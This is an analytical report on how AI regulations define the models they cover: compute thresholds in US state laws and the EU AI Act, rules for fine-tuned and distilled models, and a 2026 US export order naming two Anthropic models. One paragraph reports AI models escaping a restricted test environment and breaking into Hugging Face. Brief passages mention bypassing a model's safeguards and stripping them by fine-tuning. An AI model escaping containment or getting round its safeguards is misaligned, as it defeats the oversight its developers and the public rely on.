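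All three acts define a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained on more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that Illinois modelled its act largely on the other two. None of the acts has a similarity clause or sets a minimum cost for the model.

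The state laws that followed use the size of the company instead. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer" and has the heaviest duties. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended RAISE Act, every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Large ones must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois as the first state to require independent safety audits.

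The revenue test spares small companies more directly than SB 1047's cost floor, which was meant to do the same. The law still covers a cheap model from a rich company. But a company's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its model is. A laboratory with billions from investors and no customers would escape the heaviest duties, however capable its model was.

Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, which the Biden administration chose when no model on the market had reached it. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will have exceeded it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold also doesn't count the computing power that newer "reasoning" models use each time they answer a question, so two models with equal training compute can differ widely in capability.

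These faults matter less in the state laws than they would have in SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. The state laws mainly require companies to publish and report information, and a company loses little by publishing an unnecessary report. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends them on related grounds, arguing that transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good answer to overinclusion, but it does not help with a dangerous model below the threshold, since the developer need not publish anything about it.

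### Fine-tuned models

A law that covers a model also has to specify how it treats models derived from it. An early version of SB 1047 exempted "derivative" models from most of its requirements and counted unmodified copies as derivatives. The Assembly committee pointed out that a developer could have trained a model, copied it to other hardware and claimed the exemption for the copy. The committee's amendments made developers responsible for both their models and the derivatives.

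The final bill treated a fine-tuned version as a new covered model, and the company that fine-tuned it as the responsible developer, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost more than $10 million. Below that level, the original developer remained responsible. The committee doubted that this was realistic. It noted that OpenAI's models begin to behave differently after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text), whereas leaked figures, which it warned might be unreliable, put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion. If those figures are right, fine-tuning on a 65-millionth as much text is enough to change a model's behaviour. The bill's threshold would therefore leave the original developer responsible for a great deal of fine-tuning done by others.

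The state laws instead add fine-tuning to the total. California's law, as published on Counsel Stack, counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning or other "material modifications" by the developer. A developer therefore can't avoid the law by splitting the compute between training and fine-tuning. A company that trains a model on 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and later spends another 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> improving it has a frontier model, although neither stage reached the threshold.

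New York's act defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Someone who downloads another developer's frontier model and uses a small amount of compute to remove its safeguards does not seem to fit that definition, even though the modified model is still a frontier model.

The act also requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. Large developers must explain in their published plans how they decide when a modification is substantial. The developer therefore decides whether a new version is still the same model, a question that would complicate any list of names.

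### Distilled models and the treaty's "convertible" drugs

New York briefly had a rule for distilled models. According to the State Senate's text, the RAISE Act as first signed covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and any model distilled from one of these at a compute cost above $5 million.

An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill defined distillation as using a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A model therefore had to be derived from a covered model and have similar capabilities, much as Babcock's reading of the Analogue Act required similarity in both structure and effect. The bill's two requirements excluded models that had merely learned from a few of a larger model's answers, but the text did not specify how similar the capabilities had to be.

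Two limits made the clause weaker than it looked. It applied only to models distilled directly from a model above the main threshold, so a model distilled from a distilled model fell outside it. In the earlier print, the duties also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models. A start-up that distilled another company's model for $6 million would have had a frontier model and almost no obligations. The clause would mainly have stopped large developers from releasing smaller versions of their own models outside the rules.

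The 1961 treaty's rule on convertible substances let officials control a substance because chemists could turn it into a listed drug, whereas New York's clause depended on what a model had come from. The clause more closely resembled the treaty's entry for morphine, which automatically covers esters and salts made from the drug.

The Biden order's general definition is a better match for convertibility. It included models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities, even if the developer had added safeguards. The word "easily" sets the limit that France failed to get into the 1961 treaty. An AI law needs that limit because almost any model could become dangerous with enough further training.

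Distillation is also harder to prove than convertibility. A chemist can test whether a substance converts into a narcotic, but a regulator who has a model usually still needs the developer's training records to establish where it came from.

Hochul's memorandum on signing the original act criticised it for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She was criticising the bill's treatment of large models generally. The amendments aligned the act with California's and, in doing so, removed the distillation clause and the cost floor.

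| | SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | New York, as first signed | California, New York and Illinois, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10<sup>26</sup>, which an agency could reset from 2027 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Money test | Training cost above $100 million | Training cost above $100 million | Company revenue above $500 million, for the heaviest duties only |
| Fine-tuned models | New covered model above 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and $10 million | No separate rule in the definition | Fine-tuning counts towards the 10<sup>26</sup> |
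| Distilled models | No separate rule | Covered if distillation cost above $5 million | No separate rule |

A distilled model is now covered only if its own training compute passes the threshold. Training a new model on a stronger model's outputs does not seem to be a "modification" of the stronger model, so the stronger model's compute probably does not count.

How much this matters depends on who does the distilling. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that a rule need apply to only one of several similar models if covering the rest would just duplicate paperwork, but that rules meant to prevent particular harms may have to cover distilled versions too. When a company distils its own frontier model, the public already has a report on the original, but when another company distils that model, nobody has to report on the new version or explain which of the original's safeguards it lacks.

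### Who can change the number

All three states require officials to review the law and advise the legislature, which decides whether to change it. California's law requires officials to reassess its definitions every year. New York's new AI office must report every year from 2028 and recommend any changes to the act, and Illinois's agency must do the same from 2029.

New York's AI office can also make regulations, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) presents as a major difference from California. But the power is to "implement" the act, and a regulation generally cannot override a definition in the statute that authorises it. The office can probably require more reporting from companies that are already covered, but it is much less likely to be able to lower the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> or add a rule on distillation.

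Each state's threshold therefore applies automatically, but only legislators can change the definition. This makes the laws less flexible than the bill Newsom vetoed and the 1961 treaty, whose schedules officials can extend without an amendment. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, points out that California and New York also lack the European Union's power to designate a model for its capabilities. Sexton would give such a power to the federal government so that developers do not face a different decision in every state.

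For now, a developer can do one calculation for all three states. That uniformity is useful, but it makes the definition harder to update. If California alone lowered its threshold, companies would again face different rules in different states, a problem New York had just rewritten its law to avoid.

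## The EU AI Act: a threshold, a power to designate and a published list

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 combines methods of setting scope that other laws use separately. Its strictest rules on models rest on a general definition, a compute threshold, a similarity clause, a power to designate models and a published list. Unlike a drug treaty's schedules, which determine what the treaty covers, the EU's list only records which models the Act already covers.

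The strict rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm, for example from models that make biological weapons easier to develop or that humans can no longer control. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission, which is the EU's executive, enforces the rules through its AI Office.

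### A moving definition and a fixed number

Article 3(64) of the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 puts any general-purpose model with such capabilities in the systemic-risk class. This standard rises as the leading models improve, unlike the fixed 2024 standard in California's SB 1047. A model that met the Act's standard in 2024 may therefore fall well short of it by 2027.

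This test would be about as hard for a developer to apply to its own model as California's. The Act therefore also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws (European Commission, *Article 51*, official text as of 27 July 2026). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in a week. At that rate, a thousand chips would need about a year to reach the threshold.

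Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In its answers to companies' questions, the Commission says it expects developers to estimate their compute before a large training run begins. They may choose their own method, such as basing the estimate on the model's architecture or on the hardware they use.

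Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that companies' own criteria still partly define "frontier" and that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces. This is a fair criticism of how companies decide that a model is safe. It is less convincing about which models the Act covers because, although developers calculate their own training compute, the Act sets the threshold and the Commission can change it.

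When it notifies the Commission, a developer can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, one way to do this is to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Safeguards generally don't count, because the Commission regards them as managing a risk that the model still presents. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, and end only when it tells the developer that it agrees.

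As the technology improves, the threshold matches the definition less well. When legislators agreed on 10<sup>25</sup> operations, only a handful of models exceeded it, and those were among the best in the world. A model that only just exceeds it today is probably far behind the leaders, so its developer has good grounds for a rebuttal. If many developers are in this position, rebuttals will become routine, although the drafters meant them for exceptional cases.

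### Below the threshold

Article 51 seems to cover some models below the threshold automatically. It puts a model in the systemic-risk class if appropriate tests show high-impact capabilities, and exceeding 10<sup>25</sup> operations is only one way to establish this. *Legal Considerations* describes the threshold as sufficient but not necessary. On this reading, a developer whose model matched the best ones using only 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations would have to comply without any official decision. The Act would then contain a similarity clause that applies automatically, much like the one California dropped.

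The European Commission reads the Act more narrowly. It does not expect developers below the threshold to notify it or follow the strict rules unless it has designated their model. In practice, the similarity clause therefore applies to a model only after the Commission decides to designate it. The Commission's guidelines on the Act are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission also enforces the Act, so developers of undesignated models below the threshold face little risk of enforcement for now.

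The Commission can designate a model if either its capabilities or its impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. This power is broad, since a fairly ordinary model might qualify on impact alone because so many people use it. The Commission must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, the first three are the number of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), the quality or size of the training data, and the amount of training compute. Others include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and use of tools, and its number of users.

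The annex doesn't rank these criteria or set a minimum for any of them. The Commission can therefore designate a small but very capable model based on its test results, and the developer could dispute the decision by pointing to the model's modest size under the first three criteria.

Distilled models are the most likely candidates for designation because of how the rules count compute. A developer that trains a new model on a stronger model's answers must count the compute used to produce those answers, unless the data is publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the stronger model, which is usually much larger. A distilled model can therefore stay well below 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and only a designation would then bring it under the strict rules. New York's short-lived distillation clause would have covered some such models automatically.

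### A list that records

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Act does not make a provider's duties depend on whether its model is on this list.

| Model | Do the strict rules apply? | What decides this |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, not on a list | Yes | The threshold |
| Above 10<sup>25</sup>, Commission still considering a rebuttal | Yes | The threshold |
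| Above 10<sup>25</sup>, Commission has accepted a rebuttal | No, from the day it informs the developer | The Commission's decision |
| Below 10<sup>25</sup>, as capable as the best models | Not in practice, unless designated | The Commission's decision |

An out-of-date EU list would mislead readers about which models the Act covers, but it would not release any developer from its duties. In this respect the list resembles the optional American list of fentanyl variants more than a drug treaty's schedules.

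Even a list that only records models needs a rule for deciding when a new version is a new model. The European Commission counts everything a developer makes from one large pre-training run (the first and usually most expensive stage of training) as the same model, even if the developer sells a later version under a new name. The Commission chose this rule for legal certainty, because it found it hard to say which changes to a model should matter.

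One entry could therefore cover a whole series of releases, so a list of names would stay useful for longer. But outsiders could not always tell which products an entry covered. The Commission accepts that working out whether a release is a new model may require unpublished technical details.

When another company makes the changes, however, it becomes responsible for the modified model only if the changes are significant. The Commission would normally expect that to be the case if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model trained on 10<sup>26</sup>. Stripping out a model's safeguards with a little fine-tuning would take far less compute.

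### Who could block a designation

The Commission can start the designation procedure on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. In both cases, the Commission alone makes the finding and takes the decision. The 1961 treaty, by contrast, allowed no permanent listing without a finding from WHO.

The developer has fewer ways to resist than a government had under the treaty. It can ask the Commission to reassess a designation, but only after six months and with new, detailed reasons. It could also challenge the decision in the EU courts.

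The two procedures share a weakness, which is that nobody has to act. Under Article 52, the Commission "may" designate a model, with no deadline even after an alert from the scientific panel. It also has to find out about the model first. Only developers above the threshold must report themselves, so for models below it the Commission must rely on its own monitoring, the panel or outsiders.

The Commission is also open to political pressure. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in July 2025 France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, given the economic and geopolitical harm that could result if other countries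 did not follow. For the same reasons, they might hesitate to designate a European start-up's efficient model. They might also worry, as some governments did over LSD, that one designation would make it hard to explain why similar cases were left alone. There is no public evidence that such worries have stopped a designation.

Changing the threshold is more exposed to politics than designating a single model. The Commission would change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can block. Neither can veto the designation of a single model.

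### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or designated any model below the threshold. Article 52 sets no date for publication, but developers have had duties under these rules since August 2025.

The threshold is still 10<sup>25</sup>. The Digital Omnibus, a recent package of amendments to the Act, did not change Article 51. The Commission has been studying a change. It assembled a pool of outside experts in September 2024, and in October 2025 it presented their six reports, including one on training-compute thresholds (European Commission, 2025). But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) found in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one.

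The designation criteria have had even less attention. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission document from February gave further work on them low priority. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises the same document, lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities and notes that the low-priority items might still go ahead in 2026. The Commission can already designate models using the existing criteria in Annex XIII, but the document suggests that the Commission was not preparing to make much use of this power.

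The AI Office is enforcing the rules even though the list is missing. On 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their stricter duties. The Office evidently had its own view of which companies those were, presumably based in part on their notifications, but the public has no way to check it. A business that builds products on someone else's model can't look up whether the strict rules apply to that model. Article 52 also doesn't require a list of accepted rebuttals, so there might be no public record of a successful one.

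Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of models and require developers to correct problems. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can restrict a model's availability and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Office has few people to use these powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance. Because the Commission treats later versions from the same pre-training run as the same model, this later deadline may still cover some products released in late 2026.

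An incident in July 2026 exposed another limit on these powers. OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Office could act. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complaining that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. In Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, maintains that existing law can deal with such systems. Better wording about which models the Act covers would not have resolved the doubt, which was about when the rules apply.

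### Should the threshold go up or down?

Critics agree that the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold is out of date, but some think it covers too many models and others too few. Bertuzzi reported that it reflected the technology of late 2023 and that tens of models were likely to exceed it within months. If so, an office with a few dozen specialists would have to supervise many models that are no longer remarkable, or consider rebuttals for them.

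Maldonado makes both complaints about compute thresholds, and lists distillation and pruning (removing parts of a large model) as cheap ways to make a capable model that may fall below a threshold.

Heim and Koessler give reasons for moving a threshold in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Regulators might raise it if models near the threshold prove fairly harmless, or if cheaper computing brings many small companies under rules they would struggle to follow.

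Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. To cover only the leading models, it would have to rise with training compute, which Heim and Koessler estimate grows about fourfold a year. After three years, a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have to be about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup>. To cover every model as capable as the best of late 2023, the threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, it would have to be about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> after the same three years. No single number could serve both aims, because the two thresholds differ by a factor of about a thousand.

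The Act's text fits the first aim better. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission also says that an update would keep the threshold singling out the most advanced models. But a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon does not become safer because better models exist. If the Commission raised the threshold far enough, such a model could leave the systemic-risk class while still dangerous. Society may have adapted to the danger by then, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, but the Act doesn't require that before the Commission raises the threshold.

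The Commission has powers that address both complaints. It can accept rebuttals from developers of unremarkable models and raise the threshold if there are too many of them. It can also designate a model below the threshold that presents systemic risk because of its reach or its scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks). This is a better answer than the American state laws offer, because officials there can do neither. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute only as a first filter, followed by closer evaluation, and thought the Act mostly did this.

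Most of this answer is still untested. Until the Commission designates a model below the threshold, developers won't know how much evidence it needs, how long it takes to decide or how it weighs a model's small size against its abilities.

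## The US export order that named Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had no threshold or definition to apply, so it named them in a letter to the company. This appears to be the only time a government has controlled AI models by name. Nobody doubted that the order covered both models, but people argued about whether the department had the power to issue it and why it had named only these two.

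### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

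Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to export "the Mythos or Fable models" anywhere, or to give any "foreign person" access to them. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the requirement applied until further notice and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order also applied to some of Anthropic's own staff. Officials had learned of a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic considered the bypass minor.

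Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The company's other models stayed available.

Lutnick then relaxed the order in two further letters.

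| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign person | Licence needed for any foreign person |
| 26 June | No licence needed for listed partners, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own; still needed for others | No change |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed |

The second letter had an annex naming the trusted partners, more than 100 American companies and government agencies according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Mythos 5 came back first although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. It was meant for a limited number of organisations, which the department could name one by one, as it could not do with the public who used Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list of partners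 "at any time".

By 30 June Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick withdrew the controls but reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers for a company that sued over the order, points out that the withdrawal letter sets no criteria for reimposing controls and provides no hearing or appeal.

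### What an "is-informed" letter does

The Commerce Department usually restricts an export by publishing a rule that applies to every seller. It can instead privately send one company an "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a rule requires, and that the department had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

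The department could also act without other agencies' agreement. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Under the 1961 drug treaty, by contrast, either WHO or the Commission on Narcotic Drugs could keep a drug off the list by doing nothing.

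Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an export-control expert told Reuters the department had never used this power before. The second is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

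Both grounds have gaps. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners from every country, including allies. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the fear of foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do, but they know of no precedent for extending this ground to the whole world. One could reply that a Chinese agency might open an account in Canada. The statute requires the department to follow an interagency and public notice process before it identifies an emerging technology. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the Office of Representative Liccardo, two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether the department had done so. Kessler's reported answers a month later do not address public notice.

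### Is using a model an export?

A more basic objection is that Anthropic was not exporting anything. A customer sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, while the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The bureau still has all three on its website.

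In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown's lawyers treat the bill as evidence that the department does not yet have this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

The government has two possible replies. Rozenshtein, who calls the legal framework "facially plausible", notes that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Some of a model's answers might qualify, such as those that help with a cyberattack. But this would justify controlling only the dangerous answers, and Lutnick's order also covered harmless ones, such as help with a wedding speech. The government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not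 block dangerous answers while allowing harmless ones.

The other reply concerns distillation. If a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable's answers, access to Fable might amount to a transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. Programmers can sometimes do so, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is helpful, but it is weaker if distilling a model is easier than reconstructing source code, and AI developers distil models routinely.

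The department's case was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees, because some of them may handle the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest fit for export controls. Yet these employees were among the first people Lutnick exempted, perhaps because Anthropic needed them to fix the problem.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, attributes the difficulty to an export control system built for things that cross borders. Listing models by name doesn't solve this, because the Commerce Department could identify both models correctly and still lack authority over people who use them remotely.

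Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that it went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the suit after the department withdrew the controls, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on the order, so the department can try the same approach again. If it also withdraws the next order within weeks, a court may never review that one either.

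### Which Mythos, which Fable?

Lutnick's June letter described the models in two ways. Harvard Law Review quotes a licence requirement on "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", while the letter's sentence about exports refers only to "the Mythos or Fable models". The withdrawal used the shorter phrase again, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The shorter phrase most naturally refers to the two version 5 models, but on its own it could cover every version with either name.

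The difference mattered immediately because Anthropic had been sharing an earlier version, Mythos Preview, since April. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that two American firms, Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the preview after the order. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had invited to the same programme, learned that it would not get access.

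If the order covered only version 5, it did not stop Anthropic from giving the European agency the preview. If it covered every version, Cisco's American staff could keep using the preview but their foreign colleagues needed a licence. Anthropic may have assumed out of caution that the order covered every version, or it may have planned to give the agency version 5. It did not explain how it decided. The order named only two models but still left some doubt about which versions it covered, much as the 1971 drug schedules did about salts.

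The same doubt applies to successors. The order would not have covered a Mythos 6 under the narrow reading, but would have under the wide reading unless Anthropic gave the model a new name. Neither reading depends on what the model can do. The department withdrew the order before it had to choose between them.

A model's name also doesn't indicate its safeguards, which affect how dangerous the model is in practice. Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's safeguards before the release on 1 July but kept the name. An order that names a model therefore needs a way to account for changes made under the same name, and Lutnick could do so only by writing another letter.

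In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give the government early access to future models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. The promise covers models based on their capability rather than their name, but it is voluntary, and Anthropic would be the first to judge which of its models qualify.

### The models the order left out

The order applied only to Anthropic, although the company said on 12 June that the capability at issue was "widely available from other models", including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, had matched the results that worried officials.

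Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter supporting its position. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, described the danger as much more serious, according to Rozenshtein. Kessler said that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, but officials do not seem to have published the one behind this order.

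Whether the order left out models it should have covered depends on its purpose. If officials wanted to stop foreigners from doing what the reported results showed, naming two models was nearly useless, since people could do the same with several others. If they wanted to keep foreigners from using the full abilities of Mythos 5, those two may have been the right models to name. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and that Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. The four members of the House asked whether the capability was unique to one model and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. Without answers to both questions, outsiders cannot tell whether the department chose the right models.

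Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* mentions speculation that the government was using the order to target Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's public delight at the order added to the suspicion. It remains unproven, and what happened next to OpenAI counts somewhat against it.

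### GPT-5.6 and the polite request

OpenAI was about to release its own model, GPT-5.6. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI released the model two days later, but only as a preview for about 20 government-approved organisations. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request and planned a general release within weeks. It added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

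According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI presented its arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. Some evidence supports this. A source told Axios that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before the order against Anthropic, and no letter required it to get a licence. But Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, write that OpenAI acted under pressure. OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market. In July Kessler said that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate.

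Much as with Mythos 5 after 26 June, only organisations that the government had approved could use GPT-5.6. However, OpenAI held back a new model, while Anthropic had to withdraw two that customers had already built into their products. The request was also harder to contest, because a company waiting for GPT-5.6 had no order to challenge, whereas Legion could sue over a letter.

### Why name a model in an emergency?

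The best argument for listing models by name is speed. Lutnick's order took effect the day he sent it, while listing some drugs under the UN treaties has taken years. If a model gave foreign intelligence services a dangerous new ability, a government could not wait for a new statute or even an ordinary regulation.

Names are also clear to the company that has to comply. Apart from the doubt about the preview, Anthropic knew at once which products to shut off. If Lutnick had instead restricted every model of "similar capability", effective immediately, OpenAI, Google and others would have had to decide that evening whether to shut down their own services, under threat of criminal penalties. Anthropic's complaint about the order, that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to everyone, is an equally good argument against a hasty similarity clause.

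An order naming a model can also serve as a stopgap until officials write a general rule. Just Security notes that "is-informed" letters often come before broader public restrictions. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that the department could likewise identify the technical features of AI that concern it and publish a control that applies to every developer. The DEA's temporary listing of fentanyl variants in 2018 was a similar stopgap.

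That listing would have lapsed if Congress had done nothing, so legislators had to return to the question. Lutnick's order had no end date. It lasted only 18 days because Anthropic and the department reached an agreement, which bound no other developer. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but for now he pointed to the voluntary framework in the president's executive order of 2 June. He also doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

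### Secrecy, rivals and a two-week-old list

Anthropic's customers received no warning of the order and no official explanation afterwards. They learned its wording only because journalists obtained the letter. In August five senators wrote to complain of "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They asked for consistent treatment of developers with comparable capabilities and a way for companies to present technical evidence and appeal.

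A government can name models without this secrecy. The UN notifies every party when it lists a drug, and the EU's AI Act requires a public list of models. Within days, Commerce could have published the names, a general reason and an expiry date, and kept the sensitive details classified.

Unequal treatment is harder to avoid, because naming one company's model leaves its competitors free to take the customers. The senators say the share price of one Chinese AI laboratory roughly doubled after the shutdown. That rise reflects investors' expectations and does not show that users switched, but the worry is reasonable. A customer who loses Fable 5 can switch to another model the same day, and if that model has the same dangerous ability, the order has cost Anthropic money without making anyone safer.

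New releases soon make the problem worse. GPT-5.6 appeared two weeks after the order, and the administration thought it needed restrictions too, but a list of Anthropic's models could not cover it. Officials can issue is-informed letters quickly enough to send one for each new model, but they would have to hear about each one in time and be willing to treat its developer as they had treated Anthropic. They would also need another way to restrict models from Chinese developers, on whom American export licensing has little effect.

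## The US executive order's secret benchmark and the bills in Congress

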